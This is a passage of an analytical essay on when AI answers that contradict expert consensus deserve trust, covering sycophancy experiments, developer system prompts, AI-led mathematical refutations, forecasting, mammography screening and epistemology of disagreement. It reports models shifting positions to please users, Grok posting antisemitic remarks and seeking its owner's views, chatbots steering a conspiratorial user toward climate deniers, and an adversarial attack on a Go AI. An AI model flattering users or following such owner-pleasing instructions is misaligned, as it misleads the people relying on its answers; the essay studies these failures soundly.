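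A model can also read the wrong documents or misjudge what it reads. When the UNESCO–UCL researchers gave models a piece of evidence and asked whether it supported or contradicted a scientific claim, even the strongest were right only 71% to 77% of the time. So a model that changes its answer after reading a new study may have misunderstood the study.

An AI's answer can depend on which documents the user gives it. Nalven (2026), writing on a blog critical of mainstream climate science, gave several models four documents that challenge the mainstream view, to test whether this would "shift the paradigm". This is a fair test of how models respond to sources, but it isn't evidence about the climate, because someone who supplied four documents supporting the mainstream view could expect to move the models the other way.

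### The paper with Grok as its lead author

In March 2025, the journal *Science of Climate Change* published *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Cohler, Legates and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that natural causes, such as changes in the sun, explain more of global warming than human emissions do. Its first listed author is Grok 3 beta, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, followed by four people. Supporters promoted it as the first peer-reviewed climate paper led by an AI, and a blog post about it received more than a million views, according to Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?*.

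Grok generated most of the paper's text, and the human authors edited it, including Willie Soon and David Legates, who had disputed mainstream climate science for years. The paper is a review that relies heavily on a small group of earlier papers with similar conclusions, some by Soon. The journal accepted it 12 days after submission. The journal's stated aim is to publish work that contradicts the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

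People who wanted this conclusion could probably have got Grok to produce such a paper whether or not the conclusion was true. They could choose the sources, ask repeatedly and edit the result. Grok's involvement is therefore no evidence for or against the conclusion, and only the paper's arguments can support it.

Readers can check one of those arguments by subtraction. The paper says that people emit about ten billion tonnes of carbon a year, of which the oceans absorb about five and the land about three. It concludes that nature "rapidly" neutralises human emissions, but on those figures about two billion tonnes accumulate in the air every year. The paper also says that carbon dioxide stays in the air for only about four years. That is roughly true of a single molecule, but when a molecule enters the sea, another usually comes out, so the total falls much more slowly.

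Science Feedback also objects that an AI can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. That is a good rule for journals, but it has no bearing on whether the carbon figures are right. A stronger objection is that a single paper can't outweigh decades of evidence. Sometimes one can, as the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis showed, but that paper contained a new proof that anyone could check, while this one mostly repeats claims that climate scientists had already seen.

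AFP reported that experts disputed the paper's references and warned against presenting work by an AI as neutral. Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate* says the paper's authors replied with a letter demanding that AFP retract its article, and that the letter also named Grok as an author. Naming the model as an author doesn't add a second opinion to either the paper or the letter.

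Asking many models a neutral question, without choosing their sources, is a better way to find out what they conclude about the climate. The UNESCO–UCL researchers did roughly this, and the models mostly gave the accepted answers. This agreement is limited evidence that climate scientists are right, because the models learned those answers largely from text based on the scientists' own work.

### What developers and governments ask for

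Developers influence answers directly through written rules. They use some in training and put others in a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. Claude should say so plainly when the evidence is clear. When informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, it should by default give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinion. Claude may reach unconventional conclusions in a discussion, but should keep a strong default towards conventional behavior.

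In the 2025 versions of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to describe the significant views on a disputed subject and to give more attention to those with better evidence. It also states that the factual content of an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and that a model shouldn't change its position just to agree with the user. None of the 15 models in the UNESCO–UCL experiment met that standard, whichever company made them. Users still need tests to find out how a model behaves, because a published rule only describes what the developer wants.

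xAI has gone further in encouraging dissent. It began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, and one of them told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July 2025 the company added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. It removed the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks. That same month, xAI acknowledged that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what the company or Musk had said on the subject.

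An instruction to be sceptical will produce more dissent, but the extra dissent is useful only if the model can identify which consensuses are wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, contradicts the experts on 20, and is right on 12 of those. Its developer then instructs it to trust experts less, and it contradicts them on 75 and is right on 15. It has found three more of the experts' mistakes, but its accuracy on disagreements has fallen from 60% to 20%. An instruction to stay close to the experts would leave fewer dissents, which might be more reliable, but users would never hear about some of the experts' mistakes.

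Governments have started to set rules too. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the language models that US federal agencies buy. The order requires these models to be "truth-seeking", which means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also requires ideological neutrality, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models shouldn't favour.

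Few people would object to the truth-seeking requirement as written, but the order provides no way to decide what is true when an agency and a developer disagree. A company that wants to keep a government contract therefore has a reason to avoid answers that officials dislike, even if they are correct. The order lets suppliers show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts, which could help users if the companies also made them public. For example, someone who knows that a developer has instructed a model to distrust the media can take that into account when the model contradicts a newspaper.

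### The user's own part

The last influence on an AI's answer is the conversation itself. During the COP30 climate summit in 2025, the campaign group Global Witness asked chatbots the same climate questions while posing as two users, one with conventional beliefs and one with conspiratorial ones. Some chatbots gave both users scientific information, while others encouraged the conspiratorial user to follow climate deniers, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. The Nerve's *A solid line-up of truth-tellers* reports that Grok was one of those that gave that user climate denial content.

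Global Witness's finding may be compatible with the UNESCO–UCL finding that a claimed identity alone made no difference, because the UNESCO–UCL experiment scored answers to factual questions, while Global Witness also looked at what the chatbots recommended. A model may answer a sceptical user's factual questions correctly and still recommend people who get the facts wrong.

A user can test for many of these influences in a few minutes. Suppose that an AI has contradicted most economists by concluding that rent control makes housing cheaper in the long run. The user should put each of the following to it in a new conversation, with any memory of earlier chats switched off:

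- **Reword the question.** Ask whether rent control makes housing more expensive in the long run. A model that says yes to both versions is agreeing with the wording.
- **Argue the opposite side.** Object to the answer without giving reasons, then start again and object with the best argument available. Only the second should have much effect.
- **Ask in another language.** If the answer changes, it probably depends on which texts the model learned from. If it doesn't, that is only mild reassurance, since a model can make the same mistake in several languages.
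- **Remove clues to your own view.** "Why do economists get rent control so wrong?" reveals what the user thinks, and so might an earlier complaint about a landlord.
- **Ask what evidence would change the answer.** A useful reply names something specific, such as a study of rents in similar cities with and without controls. The user can then describe an imaginary study with the opposite result and see whether the answer moves. If it doesn't, the model's stated reason probably wasn't what produced the answer.

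An answer that fails these tests loses most of its value as evidence, because the model would have told a different user something else. Passing is less informative. If a model gives up right and wrong answers equally easily under pressure, the answers it keeps are no more accurate than the ones it started with. Suppose 90 of its 100 answers are right, and objections make it abandon 30 of the right answers and three of the wrong ones. Of the 67 answers it keeps, 60 are right, or about 90%. If it had abandoned seven of the wrong answers instead of three, about 95% of the answers it kept would be right.

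Cicek and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge each of 719 hypotheses ten times. It was right all ten times on about 524 and wrong all ten times on about 100. So when its answers never varied, it was right 84% of the time, only slightly better than its overall 80%. On the other 95 or so, where its answers varied, it was right about 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Consistency was therefore only weak evidence that an answer was right, though inconsistency was a strong warning. Rewording the question or arguing with the answer is a harsher test than repetition and may catch more mistakes, and researchers have developed more formal consistency tests. But a program that called every painting a copy would also be perfectly consistent, even though it would be wrong about every original.

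## How AI answers have fared where the disagreement could be checked

A mathematical proof, a repeated experiment, a biopsy, a later event or the end of a game can sometimes settle a disagreement between an AI and the people it contradicts. AI has proved spectacularly right in some of these cases, but its success rate is harder to estimate because people seldom count the cases where it was wrong.

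### Proofs

OpenAI's model refuted the exponential time hypothesis by finding a faster method for 3-SAT. The hypothesis says that, for some number *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the hardest cases with *n* variables. Computational Complexity explains that the new method's exponent is at most a constant times *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). The factor log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually drops below *cn* for every positive *c*. The factor shrinks very slowly, and with logarithms to base 2 it is still about 0.97 for a million variables and about two-thirds for 10³⁰.

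According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found its proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 16, and OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day, nine days before announcing it. Anthropic then published its own refutation, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs that let specialists see for themselves why the hypothesis fails. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams wrote that nobody should treat their part in the review as a certificate, and asked OpenAI for all its raw data.

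It is less clear how firmly specialists had believed the hypothesis. In 2018 Williams published rough likelihoods for a list of open conjectures, which Seto reproduces in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Williams, one of the best-known doubters of the exponential time hypothesis, still gave it a 70% chance of being true. Williams gave only 25% to a stronger version, which says roughly that no method can do much better than trying every combination once the clauses in the formula get long. In the slides for *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Williams called disbelief in that version the minority opinion.

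Williams also gave 80% to P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Fortnow replied in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018) that the remaining 20% should be close to zero. Fortnow had been more cautious about the stronger exponential time hypothesis, writing in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in such assumptions, although computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

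The reasons for believing the exponential time hypothesis were also thin. In the old note that Computational Complexity published after the refutation, Gasarch's main reason was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed. The case for P ≠ NP is also supported by a theorem that a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Gasarch wished for a similar theorem for the exponential time hypothesis, but there wasn't one, and he labelled the rest of his case "just my opinion".

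The hypothesis was a consensus, but researchers used it mainly as a working assumption. They proved theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem is hard". Those theorems are still correct, but they no longer show that the other problem is hard, and they don't show that it is easy. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in California, said that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. That shows how much he relied on the hypothesis, not how sure he was of it. Anyone who judged the profession's confidence by counting papers would have overestimated it and needed more persuading than Williams did.

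In the same month, Anthropic refuted two more of Gasarch's favourite assumptions, both by small margins. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of *n* whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. A clever method takes about *n*² steps, and computer scientists widely believed that no method could get the exponent below 2. The new method takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. On a list of a billion numbers, that would save less than 2% of the steps if the two methods were otherwise equally efficient. The other assumption concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

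The experts were wrong about the exact claim, but this evidence suggests they were roughly right about how hard the problems are. Gasarch has already suggested replacing the first assumption with one that puts the limit at *n*^1.5, "at least until AI gives" something slightly faster. When an AI overturns an accepted claim, it therefore helps to check how much of the claim was wrong.

### Conjectures that were not consensuses

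The polynomial Hirsch conjecture sounds like another case in which the experts were wrong. It concerns shapes with flat faces and straight edges, in any number of dimensions. On a cube, the shortest path along the edges from one corner to the opposite corner crosses three edges. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether a shape with *n* faces in *d* dimensions ever needs more than *n* − *d* edges, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a shape in 2010 that needs about 5% more. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*²*d*, would always be enough.

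OpenAI's model showed in November 2026 that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false, but this didn't contradict a consensus. Huiberts reports that some researchers had expected the conjecture to be true and others false, and that most wouldn't have bet either way. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, the mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) recalls that volunteers in an online project he ran in 2010 tried both to prove the conjecture and to disprove it. Mathematicians call a statement a conjecture when it seems worth proving, which doesn't always mean that most of them believe it.

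Huiberts accepted the result without reading the proof because it came with a Lean certificate, so she was deferring more to Lean than to the AI. She also thinks the result has little practical importance. The conjecture matters to the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems by moving from corner to corner of such a shape, but real software uses shortcuts that the conjecture doesn't account for. The smallest shape in the AI's construction apparently has about 10^(10^19) dimensions.

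The AI came closer to dissent on a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you place *n* points on a sheet of paper, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. An OpenAI model found a better one, which gains roughly 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, and nine outside mathematicians checked and shortened the proof. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom explains that no human had found it because someone would have had to spend a long time on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong, think of translating the grid into number theory, and know a specialised part of that subject well.

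Bloom's explanation suggests that claims in other fields can also survive for as long as 80 years partly because the people able to refute them are busy trying to prove them. Where that happens, the experts' agreement is weaker evidence than its age suggests, and an AI that works patiently on the unpopular side has a real advantage.

Another example is the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial functions that move points around in space. The conjecture is that if such a function stretches or squeezes volume by the same amount everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it. Several mathematicians, including the well-known Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, produced proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the model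 Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample in more than two dimensions that is short enough to fit in a social media post. The two-dimensional version remains open.

A counterexample this short is about the best evidence a dissenting AI can offer, because readers can check it without trusting Claude or Alpöge. Anyone with enough algebra can work out whether the formula changes volume by a constant factor and whether it sends two different points to the same place. If it does both, the conjecture is false.

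### What the list of refutations leaves out

AI has also proved mathematicians right, so these refutations don't show that it is usually right when it contradicts them. OpenAI's model proved the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Kalai reports that the release that disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture also included a proof of the sunflower conjecture, about patterns in large collections of sets. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how Anthropic and OpenAI proved on the same day in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that specialists had long expected to be true.

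Fortnow made a related complaint in 2018 about people who thought P might equal NP because computer scientists had been surprised before. He wrote that they picked out the surprises and ignored the vast majority of theorems that came out as expected. He also thought all the really big surprises had come before the early 1990s. That is no longer true, but his complaint about picking examples is still fair.

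Refutations would also come first even if the experts were usually right. As Fortnow pointed out, one fast method is enough to show that a problem is easier than people thought, while showing that it is hard means ruling out every possible method. Suppose specialists believe 100 claims that a particular problem is hard, and 80 of them are true. If an AI settles half of the 20 false claims but only one in 20 of the true ones, it will refute ten and prove four. Of the claims it settles, 71% will have been wrong, although only 20% of all the claims are.

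### Proofs that failed

Estimating how often AI dissent fails in mathematics would require a list of every case where a model claimed to have refuted an accepted statement, but AI companies have mostly published the attempts that worked. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. It withdrew three of them (about 0.4%) the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month.

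That figure is too favorable to use as an error rate because it counts only mistakes that somebody found within a day. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), written the day after the release, Aaronson noted that only some of the results had Lean certificates and that apparently almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the unique games conjecture for most of her career, and she found the paper that proved it impossible to read without AI help. A mistake in a paper like that could go unnoticed for months if it had no Lean certificate. The figure also mixes manuscripts that contradicted an accepted belief with ones that confirmed a belief or answered a question on which nobody had a strong view. We don't know how many of the 722 contradicted an accepted belief.

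Sometimes people misdescribe what the AI did. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems from Erdős's collection. Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found existing papers containing the solutions. Landymore explains in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* that "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. The solutions may have been correct, but Weil was wrong to say that the problems had been unsolved.

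Lean prevents most ordinary errors, but it has critics. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) mentions an argument by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen that a Lean version doesn't correspond to the proof written in ordinary language. This would be a serious fault in the written paper, but it wouldn't necessarily cast doubt on the theorem. If the Lean version states the right theorem and the proof passes, the theorem is true whatever the paper says. Gasarch thinks Lean has a good record but is now being used in unfamiliar conditions.

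A check that anyone can run also protects correct results from bad objections. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers, the Lean version of the proof was 17 million lines long. A critic announced the same day that it had a potentially fatal flaw, and her posts spread widely among people who doubted AI. But others could run the code in hours, and a day after the announcement the organisations behind Lean and its main library said they had full confidence in the proof. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, reports that, according to experts, everything has held up. In a field without such a check, the critic and the AI's supporters could have argued for years.

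### Repeated experiments

Experiments settle disagreements more slowly than Lean does, and with less certainty. In the SCORE programme, two groups of people predicted whether findings would replicate and were right 76% and 78% of the time, while three automated systems failed to separate the findings that replicated from those that didn't. The systems predate today's language models, so their failure is weak evidence about what current AI could do.

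An AI's record of disagreeing with published results needs a baseline for comparison. About half of the papers SCORE tested failed to replicate, so a system that doubted findings at random would have been right in about half of the cases where it contradicted a published result. It could have correctly flagged dozens of studies without any ability to tell which ones would replicate.

The Center for Open Science has since run the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a competition for automated methods. It scores them with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks the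 chance is 80% expects to score 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming to be certain.

A forecaster who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. No entry did better than that in the first round, but nearly all did in the second. This is real progress, though 0.25 is easy to beat. If only 40% of the findings in a round replicated, someone who knew nothing about the individual studies could beat it by answering 40% every time, which would score 0.24. If 30% replicated, answering 30% every time would score 0.21. A forecaster who was right 77% of the time, about as often as SCORE's human groups, and always stated 77% confidence in their answer would score about 0.18.

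An entry can also beat 0.25 without being much use when it disagrees with researchers. It might be accurate about findings that everyone already suspects but poor at spotting the unsound ones that researchers believe. To find out, the organisers would also have to ask researchers for their predictions and score the machine on the findings where its predictions differ from theirs.

### Forecasts

Forecasts usually differ in degree. An AI might give an event a 70% chance when a crowd of human forecasters gives it 50%. One outcome can't show which estimate was better, but the results of a hundred such questions can. If the event happens on 65 of them, the AI's Brier score is 0.23 and the crowd's is 0.25 (lower is better). If it happens on 55, the AI scores 0.27 and the crowd still scores 0.25, so the AI does worse even though it was right to put the chance above 50%. The two scores are equal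 at 60 events, halfway between the forecasts.

This is hard to see in overall scores. Suppose the AI and the crowd differ only on those 100 questions and give identical forecasts on 900 others, both scoring 0.08 on them. In the better case for the AI, its overall score is 0.095 and the crowd's is 0.097. The two scores are nearly the same, but someone deciding whom to believe on the 100 questions would have good reason to choose the AI.

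Language models have been catching up with the best human forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported adjusted Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. It expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026 if the trend continued. Models have improved a lot since that report, so we can't infer the current gap from the 2025 scores. Even equal overall scores wouldn't show whether superforecasters or models tend to be right when they disagree.

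In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that searched the news and then made forecasts. It was less accurate than the crowd, with a Brier score of 0.179 against 0.149. But an average of the two that gave most of the weight to the crowd did slightly better than the crowd alone. If the system's departures from the crowd had been only random noise, mixing them in would have made the forecasts worse. So a less accurate source can be worth listening to when it disagrees, as long as people move only slightly towards it.

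### Diagnoses

In medicine, a biopsy or a patient's later health can show who was right. In Campagner and colleagues' analysis, endoscopists did well to keep their own answer when a real AI tool contradicted them, but the result in breast screening has been different.

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI each examined mammograms from about 55,000 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, looked separately at mammograms that only one of the three had flagged. When only the AI had flagged the mammogram, radiologists called back 4.6% of the women, and 22% of those called back had cancer. When only one radiologist had flagged it, they called back 14.2%, and 3.4% of those called back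 had cancer.

The radiologists called back 46 of every 1,000 women whose mammograms were flagged by the AI alone, and found about ten cancers. When one radiologist alone had flagged the mammogram, they called back 142 of every 1,000 and found about five. They seem to have been too reluctant to follow the AI and too willing to follow each other. The 22% cancer rate among women called back after an AI flag exaggerates the difference, because the radiologists acted on only the most suspicious of the AI's flags, but they still found more cancers per AI flag than per radiologist flag.

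On these figures, the AI could have been wrong in up to 99% of the cases where it alone saw something suspicious. The true share is probably lower, since the women who weren't called back had no biopsy and some may have had undetected cancers. But even at 99%, finding ten cancers that both radiologists had missed would justify a second look at 1,000 mammograms. When one radiologist saw something suspicious but the AI and the other radiologist didn't, the AI was right about nearly 97% of the women who were called back. A single accuracy figure for all disagreements would have hidden this difference.

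The missing biopsies are an example of a general problem. Doctors investigate a warning when they find it believable, so most of the disagreements that get checked are ones where experts already half accept the AI's answer. If the AI's best catches are the ones that look least plausible to a radiologist, the record will understate how useful it is.

### Games of Go

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was so strange that some professional commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human professional would play it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game and won the match four games to one.

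People often tell this story to show that an AI can be right when every expert thinks it is wrong. AlphaGo probably was right, but winning the game is weak evidence for that, because a much stronger player can make a poor move and still win. A better test would have strong players or programs finish the game many times from that position, with and without the strange move. AlphaGo also misjudged the position after an unexpected move by Lee in the fourth game, and went on to lose.

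Later programs became far stronger than any human, but people then found a simple way to beat them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program. Ordinary amateurs could beat the new program, but it won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help. KataGo's developers trained it against the attack, but researchers found new versions of the attack that still worked.

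An amateur watching one of these games could correctly say that the ring is about to be captured while KataGo rates its own position as winning. KataGo's record of beating professionals wouldn't help anyone see that the amateur is right. Such positions hardly ever came up in normal play, so even millions of ordinary games wouldn't have revealed the weakness, but they came up constantly once somebody looked for them.

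For the same reason, an accuracy figure measured on ordinary questions doesn't apply to an answer that a user got by rephrasing a question until a chatbot contradicted the experts.

### What a useful record would contain

None of these examples comes from a record designed to measure how often AI is right when it contradicts a consensus. The people keeping such a record would have to choose the questions, write down the AI's and the experts' answers, and specify what would settle each question, all before anyone knew who was right. They would also have to include the questions on which the AI agreed with the experts, to show how often it disagreed.

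For each disagreement, the record should state how confident both sides were. Refuting a hypothesis that a leading sceptic considered 70% likely is a lesser achievement than refuting one that nobody doubted. The record should also separate disagreements by direction, as the mammograms show, and note whether the question arose in normal use or from someone trying to get a particular answer.

The record of disagreements would need to be fairly large. If an AI is right in 14 of 20 disagreements, its long-run accuracy on such disagreements could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. With 140 right out of 200, the range narrows to between about 63% and 76%. Disagreements with a firm consensus are rare, so collecting 200 of them in one field could take thousands of questions. By then the developer may well have replaced the model, and someone would have to check whether the record still applies to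 the new one.

The unsettled cases belong in the record as well. Suppose an AI contradicts the experts 100 times, an arbiter settles 30 of the disputes, and the AI was right in 24 of those. Its accuracy on the settled disputes is 80%, but its accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 24%, if it was wrong in every unsettled case, to 94%, if it was right in every one.

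## Why contested questions have no impartial judge

Lean proofs, biopsies and repeated experiments can settle a disagreement between an AI and the experts because both sides accept the result. Contested questions have no comparable test, and any attempt to create one is circular. We have to compare a source's answers with the correct ones to find out whether it is reliable on the question, but we need a source we already know to be reliable to find out which answers are correct.

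### The problem of the criterion

Philosophers call this circle the *problem of the criterion*, which goes back to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* reduces it to two questions: which claims are true, and how can we tell which are true? Answering either one seems to require answering the other first.

In the twentieth century, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described three responses to the problem that we need a good method to identify true claims, but need true claims to identify a good method. Particularists assume that certain claims are true and use them to find a good method. Methodists assume that a certain method is good and accept whatever claims it supports. Sceptics say that we can't identify either true claims or good methods. Chisholm thought each response takes for granted something the other two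 deny. He preferred particularism because he thought we do know many things, but he didn't think the problem had a solution.

People who test an AI's moral judgement usually start with particular cases they feel sure about. A tester might check that the AI condemns slavery and torture before listening to what it says about eating meat. This check rules out very bad systems, but almost every AI and person would pass, so it can't show whether the AI is a better judge of meat-eating than most people. To make the test harder, the tester has to add questions people disagree about, and then the AI's score depends on the tester's own answers.

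A methodist might instead decide that the right answer is whatever follows from giving all suffering equal weight, and trust the AI that applies this rule most consistently. But many people who eat meat would reject the rule, so they have no reason to accept the AI's answer.

Medicine has the same circularity, since doctors also had to start from some assumptions when they decided to trust biopsies. It rarely matters there, because people on both sides of most medical disputes share those starting assumptions. To settle a dispute, both sides must agree on an arbiter before they know its verdict, but they don't need a philosophical proof that it is reliable. On a contested question, they usually can't reach that agreement.

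*Reflective equilibrium* is an attempt to avoid choosing between claims and methods. A person starts with all her beliefs, about both particular cases and general principles, and revises whichever fit worst until the whole set is coherent. An AI could do this across thousands of cases and find conflicts that no person would notice. But people who start with different beliefs can end up with different but equally coherent sets. When two beliefs conflict, the AI also has to choose which one to give up, and people can disagree about that choice as easily as about the original question.

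### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A layperson may still be able to judge the sources without judging the question. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence she could use to choose between two experts who contradict each other: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. When one of the two is an AI and the question is contested, evidence about interests remains fairly useful, track records remain partly useful, and the other three kinds lose most of their value.

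Laypeople often can't assess an expert's arguments directly because they don't know whether the premises are true. Goldman suggests that they can still notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other has no reply. He is more cautious about quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too. A language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection within seconds, whether or not it is right. Having an answer to every objection is therefore much weaker evidence of being right for a language model than for a person.

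Agreement adds nothing when one source repeats another, and Goldman shows that it can also add nothing when the second source only sometimes follows the first. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and one AI's acceptance of it raises the odds to 3 to 1. If a second AI accepts 80% of the true claims that the first accepts and 80% of the false ones, its agreement leaves the odds at 3 to 1. If it accepts 90% of those true claims and 60% of the false ones, its agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 4.5 to 1.

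We can't tell which of these describes the second AI without knowing which of the claims were true. On a contested question we don't know that, so the best substitute is to look at how each source reached its answer.

Third parties appraise human experts through degrees, licences and professional ratings, and AI systems through test scores and regulators' approvals. Goldman points out that credentials rest largely on agreement with the people who award them, because a student must show that she has mastered what her examiners consider the basic facts and methods. An AI that passes a profession's exams has shown that it isn't ignorant, but the profession can't appraise it neutrally once the AI contradicts it.

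Interests are easier for a layperson to investigate, because she can find out who paid for a study without knowing whether its conclusion is true. Goldman cites research on economic studies of cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those sponsored by non-profits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Similarly, an AI's claim that data centres do little environmental harm deserves extra suspicion if its developer builds data centres, while a claim that hurts the developer deserves less.

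Usually both sides have something at stake, though. Art Recognition gains publicity from a surprising Caravaggio attribution, and historians who accepted a rival version have reputations to protect. Goldman also warns that outsiders have trouble detecting a bias shared by a whole field. Even a clear conflict of interest on one side doesn't show that the other side is right.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson can't predict whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomers were right. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't.

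No future observation will show whether eating meat is wrong. The question about rent control can be partly checked, because an AI and a group of economists could each predict rents in particular cities over the next ten years. If the AI's predictions were more accurate, that would support its claim that rent control makes housing cheaper in the long run. It would do much less to support a claim that rent control is fair, because fairness also depends on how to weigh the interests of current tenants against those of people who want to move in.

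### Disagreements with no neutral ground

Under Elga's rule, a person must set aside her reasoning about the disputed question when she estimates her chance of being right. The rule works well for arithmetic, but Elga argues that it often gives no answer in moral and political disputes. His example is two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible.

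Ann can set aside her reasoning about abortion. But she and Beth have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. She could try setting aside the whole group of questions, but she would lose most of what she uses to judge anyone's moral views. Elga concludes that there would then be no fact about how reliable she considers Beth.

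An AI doesn't avoid this problem by proving its ability elsewhere, because people with different moral outlooks disagree about how well such ability predicts good moral judgement. Elga considers a similar point about Beth, who might be good at mathematics, etiquette or film criticism. An AI that proves famous theorems will impress someone who thinks ethics is mainly a matter of careful reasoning, but however many it proves, it won't impress someone who thinks ethics requires compassion, faith or experience of suffering.

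Elga's view has the uncomfortable consequence that people should give the most weight to advisers who share their views on related questions. If they think an adviser has been wrong often enough, her disagreement should even make them more confident in their own view. A conservative and a progressive who both reasoned this way could end up trusting different AI systems, and each could treat disagreement from the other's system as evidence for their own side.

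Elga doesn't think that every moral dispute goes this deep. If Ann and Beth shared most of their political outlook and disagreed only about abortion and a few related issues, Ann might consider Beth nearly as good a judge as herself. It is easier to find where a disagreement begins with an AI, because a user can ask it hundreds of related questions. Sometimes the disagreement will begin with a factual question, such as when a fetus can first feel pain, and evidence may then help. But asking these questions measures how much the AI agrees with the user, and a sycophantic system can easily fake agreement.

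The two sides also have no agreed theory of disagreement to rely on. Elga defends the *equal weight view*, on which people should give an equally good judge's conclusion the same weight as their own. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that some philosophers reject this view. Anyone who holds it and considers those philosophers her equals would therefore have to become less confident in it.

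### Subjects where only the competent can recognise competence

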